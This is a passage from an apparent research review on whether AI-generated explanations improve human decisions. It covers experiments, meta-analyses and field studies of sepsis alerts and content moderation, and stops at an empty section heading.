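Marusich and colleagues tested whether the wording of a rationale changes decisions. They recruited 320 members of the public online. Each person read 20 short profiles and judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

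The prompts for each style differed only in their last instruction, and the researchers used only profiles whose prediction stayed the same across styles. The strength of the wording therefore did not indicate whether the prediction was right.

People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not detectably change in any group.

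The flat accuracy shows little by itself. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so by the earlier formula, following it five percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have raised accuracy by only two points. An experiment with 80 people per display could easily have missed that. It matters more whether the extra reliance was on right or wrong predictions. With the prediction alone, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often than before, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The result is still striking because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a nurse may wait days for such feedback and a moderator may never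 get it.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the results were published. The researchers also generated explanations with newer models, and because the texts were similar, they don't expect the pattern to change much.

### A gain in accuracy among car buyers

Written explanations did improve decisions in Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or evaluated used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings. Three independent experts had determined the correct answers. The language model GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on every listing and was right on exactly 75% of them.

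Some participants saw one overall verdict. Others also saw a verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications, such as mileage and age. Half of each group also read explanations. The rates of following right and wrong advice below come from the paper's breakdown of all decisions.

| Display | Correct decisions | Followed right advice (R) | Followed wrong advice (W) | R − W, in points |
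|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 |
| Separate verdicts as well | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 |
| Separate verdicts as well, all explained | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", by 2.1 points when people saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they saw all three. The average effect was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test but only borderline on a two-sided test.

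This is a real benefit, and most of it came from people following a fairly good adviser more often. Across both comparisons, explanations raised R by 4.7 points. W rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Every group scored below the 75% that anyone could have reached by accepting every verdict.

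If R and W shifted by the same amounts with a sepsis alert that is right one time in five, accuracy on flagged patients would fall by about one percentage point. Accuracy would not change if the alert were right a third of the time. This is a rough projection from car buyers to nurses, and it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, showing both verdicts reduced how often people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had no effect. The researchers had chosen listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants apparently took it as confirmation, though both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. Showing clinicians separate verdicts on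 a patient's scan and blood tests might falsely reassure them in the same way.

### Innovation screeners and general practitioners

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) included people with more experience of the task. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, and had 228 evaluators screen 48 real proposals for improving health equity. Of the evaluators, 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community volunteers.

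The screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round. They did this without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale. GPT-4 also named the criterion on which a proposal failed. Some criteria were objective, meaning a screener could settle them from facts, and others called for personal judgement.

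With either kind of AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones it made screeners 12 points more likely to follow the recommendation. It swayed the experts as much as the volunteers.

That last result is a reason not to assume that experience protects people. Journalists resisted wrong flags better than crowdworkers in the disinformation experiment, but the news items they judged were either true or false. When a criterion is subjective, people have nothing to look up, so they resist a confident paragraph less. Many disputes about whether a post is dehumanising are subjective in this way. The experiment with the proposals also can't show that the 12 points were a mistake, because nobody knows which proposals deserved to fail on subjective grounds. The experts knew the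 programme, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the health problems that the proposals addressed.

Judging by their mouse movements, some screeners may have checked GPT-4's recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to read. Close reading may have helped them spot weak reasoning, but screeners who already disagreed may also have clicked around to find support for their view.

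In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI. Each worked through 40 cases in which cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation could look alike. They had up to 90 seconds with the patient's details before the AI's suggestion appeared, and then chose among three diagnoses. The explanation was presented as highlighted text, a table, a decision tree or a flowchart. The AI made mistakes more often in half of the cases than in the other half.

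The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3%. Doctors made six to ten mistakes in the 220 diagnoses with each format, far too few to reveal a difference. Every doctor had an explanation in every case, so the experiment also can't show whether any format was better than the suggestion alone.

Trust varied much more than accuracy. Doctors rated their trust in the AI at an average of 4.17 out of 5 with highlighted text and 3.02 with a table, although they were right about equally often with both. More of them preferred highlighted text than any other format, often because it was familiar. They noticed when the AI became less reliable, and their average trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72.

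Format also affected time and effort. Doctors took longest with flowcharts, at 106 seconds per case, and were quickest with tables, at 88. They rated the decision tree as requiring the least mental effort. It took them 79 seconds with the more reliable AI and 107 with the less reliable one, whereas the time for tables rose only from 85 to 91. Doctors may have used the tree to check doubtful suggestions, since its branches showed which finding led to which conclusion, but it can't be confirmed from the accuracy figures that the tree helped.

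### Sources and visible contradictions

A rationale might help more if it came with something to check it against. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults recruited online, who answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, some with an explanation, some with three web links, and some with both. The last column averages people's accuracy on questions the AI got right and their accuracy on questions it got wrong.

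| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | People's accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. The exact rates would differ for ordinary questions.

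Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, though the increase was larger for right ones. Sources were the only addition that made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. With sources, people spent about 11 more seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 more when it was wrong. Several participants wrote that they changed their answer when a linked page contradicted the AI.

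Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. The linked pages in this experiment were real and generally accurate, but a system that attached irrelevant pages could seem just as credible.

A written explanation can also lead people to check less. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with non-experts, participants could inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdict whenever they liked. They did so less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is sensible as long as the flaws are noticeable, but a clinician reading a well-written summary that misreports a urine culture would see no reason to check the lab result.

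Contradictions in an explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. People also can't rely on contradictions to spot errors if better models produce fewer of them while still giving wrong answers.

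### Arguments for and against

Software can set out the case for and against several answers, rather than defending one, and leave the choice to the person. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach and called it "evaluative AI". It resembles the suggestion in the GPT-3 experiment on hateful tweets that showing arguments for both sides might reduce the risk of misleading people.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested the idea on the reporting of illegal posts. Under European law, a person who reports a post as illegal must give reasons, and on the large platforms this usually starts with choosing a legal category. The researchers used an online panel to recruit 489 ordinary users living in Germany, rather than moderators, and kept 450 after exclusions. Each looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German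 criminal law, for instance by inciting hatred or advertising drugs.

A third of the participants had no assistant. Another third had an assistant that highlighted one legal category and gave a short rationale for it. The remaining third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several categories without selecting one. Each participant with an assistant got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. When the assistant that didn't select a category was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the wrong category.

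| | One category with a rationale | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right category when the assistant was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right category when the assistant was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the assistant was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the assistant was wrong is among the largest effects of any display on people's ability to reject bad advice. It was greatest when the suggested category was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. People often noticed without help when the suggested category had nothing to do with the post. The 4.7-point disadvantage when the assistant was right could be real or due to chance.

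If both differences are taken at face value, balanced arguments lead to more correct choices overall unless the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, people would choose correctly in about 80% of cases with balanced arguments and 75% with a single suggestion. If it is right 95% of the time, they would choose correctly in about 82% of cases with balanced arguments and 85% with a single suggestion.

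The comparison changed both the arguments and the default. The single category was already highlighted when people arrived, and people tend to accept a default, so some of the 28 points may come from removing it. If so, a platform could get part of the benefit without writing any arguments. The paper's main results also include no accuracy figure for people who had no assistant, so they don't show whether either assistant was better than none.

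Choosing the right category more often did not make people better at explaining their choice. Two trained raters judged the reasons participants wrote and found no reliable difference between the three groups in how well the reasons covered the legal requirements or how deeply they were argued. Balanced arguments did not make people more restrained either. When the assistant suggested too broad a category, 91.7% of participants shown balanced arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those shown the single suggestion, though the difference could be due to chance.

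For the refugee's post about being called a rat, the argument for removal would be that it contains an insult, and the argument against would be that the author is reporting someone else's words. A moderator who saw both would at least see the context. But the extra 32 seconds are nearly twice the time the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest keeping this kind of help for uncertain cases, such as when the model has low confidence or the user disagrees with it.

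### Deciding first, or waiting

Another approach, cognitive forcing, changes when people see an explanation but not its content. It makes people less likely to accept advice without thinking, for instance by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's, or by making them wait for the AI's answer. It therefore discourages people from skipping the check, whereas an easily verified explanation reduces the effort of checking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in 2021 and, according to Mishra and colleagues' summary, found that it reduced over-reliance but required more effort.

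Later evidence on waiting is less encouraging. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, asked 68 people to verify facts with a language model that displayed its rationale immediately, after a delay, or only on request. The timing had no significant effect. The correctness of the rationale did matter, and people were more likely to adopt the advice when it was expressed with certainty and less likely when it was expressed with doubt. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of timing. Delaying the rationale is also a weaker intervention than withholding the verdict until people have made up their minds.

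Two of the larger experiments had small delays built in. Marusich and colleagues made their explanations appear word by word so that people would read them, and Mishra and colleagues kept everyone on each listing for at least 20 seconds. People followed many wrong predictions in both experiments. Neither experiment had a group without a delay, so over-reliance might have been worse without one.

Several experiments with clinicians also had participants record a decision before seeing the advice. The doctors who ordered blood products and the British GPs still gave the advice considerable weight, so recording an opinion does not make clinicians stick to it. These experiments can't show whether deciding first made clinicians more careful, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice before deciding.

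The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues comes closer to a test in practice, because its explanations helped professionals who had already done their own scoring. But most of them preferred help from the start. That preference is a problem because staff who dislike a safeguard will look for ways around it.

Cognitive forcing is hard to use on a hospital ward. The San Diego alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a flagged patient. If the software first asked "Do you suspect an infection?" only for flagged patients, the question would reveal the flag. Asking about every patient would avoid that but would multiply the work, mostly for patients who are not septic. Moderators similarly know that each post in their queue was put there for some reason. The software could still hide the suggested category and the rationale until the moderator had chosen the rule the post broke or decided that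 it broke none. This would add little work, since the moderator has to make that choice anyway.

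## What reviews and meta-analyses find

The experiments described so far disagree, and many were too small to be conclusive on their own. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise results. Because experiments score people in different ways, researchers first convert each result to a standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A value of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

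### The effect of adding an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, none newer than 2024. In every study, participants made classification decisions that had a right answer, and separate groups received different kinds of help.

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Pooled effect on performance | 95% confidence interval |
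|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The same kind of AI without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first row measures the combined effect of the AI and its explanation, and the second measures what the explanation adds. The second is the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to add a list of reasons to its existing sepsis alert. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the AI's output.

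If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean that explanations raised average accuracy by 0.9 points, or fewer than one extra correct decision in a hundred. A randomly chosen person who had explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person who saw only the AI's output about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. A person with explained AI would score higher than a person with no AI about 64% of the time.

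An experiment with separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect. Jabbour's trial of biased models, one of the largest with clinicians, had 457 in total. A trial of that size would probably show "no significant difference" even if explanations had the average effect that Haag found.

Results varied somewhat more than would be expected by chance. When Haag removed the five most extreme results, most of the excess variation disappeared and the average hardly changed (0.10). Removing extreme results is bound to reduce variation, but the nearly unchanged average shows that those five results didn't produce it.

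The pooled effect measures only accuracy, so some of it could come from explanations persuading people to agree with the AI, which would do harm if an alert is usually wrong. Haag could not test whether the effect depended on the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or differed enough from one another. We therefore can't assume that explaining a sepsis alert would have the same effect of 0.09.

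### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or reporting had distorted the result. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were missing descriptions of how participants were assigned to groups and the exclusion of participants after assignment. If an explanation makes some participants give up or stop paying attention, and the researchers exclude them, the explanation will look better than it was.

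| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The differences between these groups were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15), which could be due to chance. The best guess from the sounder studies is about half a percentage point of accuracy, under the assumption used above. The ratings were slightly generous, because Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance. However, a standard test found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

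The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attribution, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for similar cases, and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals, which show what would change the AI's output. Only the interval for feature attribution excludes zero, but that interval is also narrower because far more of the evidence concerns feature attribution.

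Haag's comparison did not include written rationales as a type of explanation. The analysis also left out explanations prepared by experts, even when an experiment had tested them, as Bansal and colleagues' did. The pooled effect therefore applies to explanations of the model. In the moderation experiments, the largest gains came from explanations of the post, which no meta-analysis has yet estimated.

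### Earlier estimates

An earlier meta-analysis reached almost the same figures as Haag with much less data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of 0.59 for explained AI against no AI, and 0.07 for explained AI against AI alone. The second estimate came from only 11 comparisons (interval −0.15 to 0.30). Eight of its nine articles are also among Haag's 27, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Haag's estimates differ mainly in being more precise.

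Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which Haag did not report. This is the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, and it is wider than the confidence interval for the average. For adding an explanation, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A hospital that adds explanations to its alerts is a new setting, so on this evidence it could see substantial benefit or substantial harm. But the range was bound to be wide with so few comparisons, and Haag's larger collection suggests that big effects in either direction are unusual.

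Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, used a stricter test. They asked whether people with AI help did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence levels from the AI significantly affected either result.

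The comparison of people's and AI's abilities mattered far more. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, letting people make the final decision cost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
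|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, that judgment comes largely from what people already know, and an explanation can't easily supply it. They propose that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to which parts of a task people and AI should each do.

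That advice goes a little further than the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and these may have differed in many other ways. Haag's estimate is a better guide to the effect of explanations because it uses comparisons within the same experiment. Still, both analyses suggest that explanations add little, if anything, on average.

### Finding out whether the AI was right

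Most participants in these experiments never learned which AI outputs were wrong, so they had little chance to discover what a bad explanation looks like. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to see whether this mattered. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and did not show participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

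The results below again compare people who had AI help with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Pooled effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This makes sense because a nurse who sees "lactate" at the top of an alert might treat the next such alert differently, but only after hearing that the first patient had only had a seizure.

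The evidence for it is thin, though. The estimate with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues checked the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But they say that only experiments can show what causes it. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues with persuasive rationales, participants saw the right answer after every decision, and explanations still made them follow more wrong predictions.

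Feedback is also much worse at work than in an experiment. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly from late or unreliable feedback. If a nurse escalates an alert and the patient gets antibiotics and recovers, nobody may know whether the patient would have developed sepsis without them. A moderator might hear about a wrong removal if the author appeals, but may never hear about abuse they wrongly left up. A hospital could send nurses the final diagnoses of patients whose alerts they had escalated or dismissed. This would be cheap to try and would help even if the explanations did not.

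### Why reviews that count studies look more encouraging

Reviews of clinical research often sound much more positive than the meta-analyses. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, from May 2026, covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies were judged too different to pool, so the review counts how many reported each kind of result.

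| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review's finding of better decisions in 23 of 34 studies seems hard to reconcile with a pooled effect of 0.09. Much of the gap probably comes from the comparison condition, because for decisions the review accepted either AI without explanations or no AI at all as the baseline. One of its examples of a positive effect is the neurosurgery experiment by Jin and colleagues, where the improvement was measured between having no AI and having a prediction with a heatmap. The review notes elsewhere that the prediction alone produced most of that improvement.

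Comparing explained AI with no AI can make explanations look helpful when they aren't. Suppose an AI's predictions alone improve performance by 0.52 standard deviations, and explanations add nothing. With 58 people in each group, about four in five experiments that make this comparison will find a statistically significant benefit. A reviewer who counted them would report that explainable AI improves decisions in 80% of studies.

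Counting studies also gives them equal weight, whatever their size. The median study in the review had 10 clinicians, and two of the studies that reported better accuracy with heatmaps had nine and four. In groups that small, one or two unusual people can determine the result, and researchers may be more inclined to write up encouraging results. The review rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because it gave that rating to every study with fewer than 10 clinicians.

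The review's better studies are less encouraging than the rest, much as in Haag's analysis. The few with a low risk of bias include the neurosurgery experiment and a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, in which more detailed explanations lowered accuracy and were harder to understand. According to the review, heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinions of AI but rarely their diagnoses.

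Opinions make up a large part of the evidence. In the table, 20 of the 22 studies of perceived usefulness were positive and the other two were mixed. But a study of 27 eye specialists in the same review found that they often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. And a higher trust score is an improvement only if the doctor had trusted the AI too little.

Only six studies explicitly tested what happens when the AI is wrong, and just two of them had positive results. Those two studies, which had 10 and 16 participants, used displays designed to make people think. One gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, much like the balanced arguments that helped people report illegal posts, and the other showed similar past cases. In another of the six, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even on cases where it had deliberately been given wrong answers.

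Partly because of these two, the authors consider similar cases and counterfactuals more promising than heatmaps. In the largest study they cite for this, the 118 participants preferred counterfactuals and trusted them more, but the review describes them as non-experts. Haag's estimates for these types of explanation are too imprecise to confirm or rule out the idea.

A broader review has the same problems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covered 140 studies and classed the results of 121 (86%) as positive, mostly in comparison with clinicians working without AI. Of the 53 studies that featured explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy, and 22 reported drawbacks such as extra mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven reported both. Strong and colleagues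 warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of how well clinicians and AI work together.

### How few of the participants were professionals

The meta-analyses have better comparisons than the clinical reviews, but most of their participants were not clinicians or content moderators. In the studies Haag pooled, participants decided whether mushrooms were edible, identified wild bees, looked for rotten strawberries and guessed which city a street photograph showed. Haag describes only one of the 33 studies as using a medical population. It recruited 81 members of two American neurology societies, who would make up about 1% of the 7,706 people in the comparison with AI alone. Explanations did not consistently improve their diagnoses, and those with more experience tended to do worse.

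Three of the 27 articles concern toxic, offensive or hateful posts. Two are the experiments by Carton and by Nguyen, whose participants were crowdworkers. In the third, people judged offensive tweets, and explanations did not improve their performance. Haag's summaries of the three mention no professional moderators. The pooled data probably include very few professionals overall, but the number is uncertain because the summaries don't give everyone's occupation.

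This is partly because Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several displays, to prevent practice from distorting the results. Researchers who can recruit only a few specialists tend to use that design, as they did with the neurosurgeons, the dermatologists and the Snapchat moderators. Excluding these experiments made the estimate less affected by practice, but it also left out much of the evidence on people who do these jobs.

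Professionals may gain less from explanations than other people because they already know the information in them, or more because they can recognise a bad reason. It is hard to say which. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, which is mildly reassuring.

A rough calculation from their confidence intervals puts two of the larger trials with clinicians on the same scale. The heatmaps that Senoner and colleagues showed to radiologists had an effect of about 0.5, far above the pooled average. In Jabbour's trial, the heatmaps' effect with the biased models was about 0.09, which could have been due to chance. So the pooled average doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit from a particular tool for a particular group of specialists, but a hospital would have to test the tool on its own staff to know whether it helps them.

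There is even less evidence about moderators than about clinicians. In the only sizeable test of professional moderators, at Snapchat, tags saved time but did not clearly change accuracy. People wrote those tags, and the tags explained the posts themselves. The pooled moderation evidence on feature attributions, the kind of explanation a classifier would produce, comes from people who don't moderate for a living.

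## Interviews and observation of systems in use

In the late 2010s, two American hospital systems introduced sepsis alerts built on machine learning. One system's alerts gave reasons, and the other's deliberately gave none. Interviews, observation and hospital records show how clinicians handled these alerts for real patients under time pressure. They are weaker evidence of the explanations' effect than an experiment would be, because neither hospital system showed reasons to some clinicians and withheld them from others.

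### An alert that gave no reasons

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, which they built for the emergency department at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. An earlier alert there had fired more than 100 times a day for certain patients, and clinicians had cancelled 86% of its notifications. For Sepsis Watch, the team asked a small group of nurses to screen the alerts. A nurse watches the risk scores on an iPad and phones the emergency doctor about every high-risk patient. The doctor, who never sees the app, decides whether to treat. At the chosen threshold, about one in five high scores was correct, a rate similar to that of COMPOSER's alerts in San Diego.

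The team did not try to explain the scores. Sepsis has several competing definitions, experts often disagree about which patients have it, and treatment follows the same protocol whatever the cause. Sendak and colleagues also point out that doctors use lab results every day without knowing how the tests work. The comparison is limited because a doctor can usually accept a potassium result without checking it, whereas most of these high scores were false alarms, so somebody had to check each one.

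An anthropologist with separate funding carried out 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and observed clinical work for more than 30 hours. The nurses did the checking, and had started opening the patient's chart before they phoned the doctor, a step that nobody had designed. One interviewee called it "due diligence", because the doctor was going to ask questions. The software didn't explain the model, so the nurses put together an explanation of the case. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision has to be explainable even though a model's output doesn't, and that getting from the output to the decision takes a lot of work.

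The app helped a little with that work by showing some facts about the patient, chosen by clinicians, beside the risk level. The study doesn't show whether a list of the model's reasons would have shortened the search through the chart further or tempted nurses to read the list over the phone and skip the chart.

The team won staff over in other ways. It ran the system silently for three months before launch and showed doctors cases the model had caught and cases it had missed. It also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label, which gave the model's accuracy and warned that the model provides no rationale for a high score. Even so, staff may have trusted the scores too much at first and adjusted with experience.

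The people who built the system wrote this account, and it contains no results for patients because the trial to measure them was still under way. It shows that a hospital can get an unexplained alert into routine use, which some advocates of explainable AI had doubted.

### Starred reasons and little time to read them

The other alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), came from Johns Hopkins University. Its page listed the measurements the model had used and starred the most important ones. The software identified these by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the risk score changed, much as Occlusion-1 does for the risk of cancer.

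*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. None fully understood how it worked. Some wrongly thought it checked whether each reading had crossed a fixed threshold, as the hospital's previous alert had done. Their incomplete understanding didn't bother them, and they did not think knowing the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision. They also had little time to explore features such as the stars. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning how its developers had tested it.

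Clinicians may want something different before they have used an alert. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, hospital staff interviewed before the launch of a sepsis alert wanted to know how the model was developed and which factors went into its predictions. They worked at a different hospital, so the contrast doesn't prove that interest fades with use, but it suggests that hospitals should be careful about designing screens from surveys of staff who haven't yet used the alert.

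Making the alert wait for a sign of organ failure may have mattered more to the TREWS users than the stars did. The developers made this change after feedback from clinicians, so that the doctor would have something to find at the bedside. The interviewed doctors put great value on examining the patient to confirm an alert. One said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." This fits Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from AI advice they can verify, although here doctors verified the alert by examining the patient rather than through an explanation. Waiting for a sign of organ failure also makes the warning later. Clinicians said that to act before symptoms appeared, they would need evidence from a trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert on a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

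The clinicians' use of the system broadly matched their stated willingness to use it. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded a verdict on 89% of them, usually within three hours. These records don't show whether the clinicians looked at the stars before giving a verdict.

The verdicts do allow a rough estimate of how well clinicians told right alerts from wrong ones.

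| Alerts with a verdict | Approximate number | Share that clinicians confirmed as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient later identified as having sepsis | 7,600 | 71% (R) |
| Patient not identified as having sepsis | 20,600 | 25% (W) |

Discernment, R − W, was therefore about 45 points, compared with about 30 for the radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. The TREWS figure is probably too high, because the retrospective definition of sepsis relied partly on orders that show a doctor suspected infection. A doctor who confirmed an alert and ordered treatment thus made the patient more likely to count as septic. The clinicians could also examine the patient, which the radiologists in the online experiment could not do.

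When patients did have sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert in the evening or at night, and when the usual symptoms were missing. They were more likely to respond promptly if they worked in the emergency department or had used the alert recently, and less likely if their unit had received many alerts in the past day. The stars were on the page at every hour, so they can't explain why clinicians dismissed more alerts at night, but workload or differences in staffing might.

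After adjustment for other differences, the median wait for an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than for those whose doctor dismissed it or didn't respond. But a doctor who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis and would probably have ordered antibiotics fairly quickly without the alert, so some of the 1.85 hours must reflect that belief.

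The benefit, whatever its true size, can't be credited to the stars, because everyone who used TREWS had them. Similarly, every nurse in San Diego had COMPOSER's top reasons. Comparing TREWS with Sepsis Watch doesn't help, since the two differed in their models, their staffing and almost everything else. A hospital could test the effect of the stars by hiding them on a random half of its alerts. With as many alerts as TREWS produced, and treating each as independent, the test would have a good chance of detecting a change of two percentage points in how often clinicians confirm false alerts. It would be far more precise than any of the experiments with clinicians.

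Clinicians either confirm or dismiss an alert, but they can follow some parts of treatment advice and not others. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, summarise a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which clinicians thought aloud while using an experimental tool that recommended treatment for sepsis. The clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and felt more confident in it, when it showed the features behind its recommendation. They found comparisons with alternative treatments especially persuasive. They often weighed parts of the advice against their own judgement instead of accepting or rejecting all of it, a process Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation". A doctor might, for instance, start the recommended vasopressor but hold back on the fluid, a decision that a hospital would misclassify if it logged only "accepted" or "overridden".

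### Two explanations for the same alert

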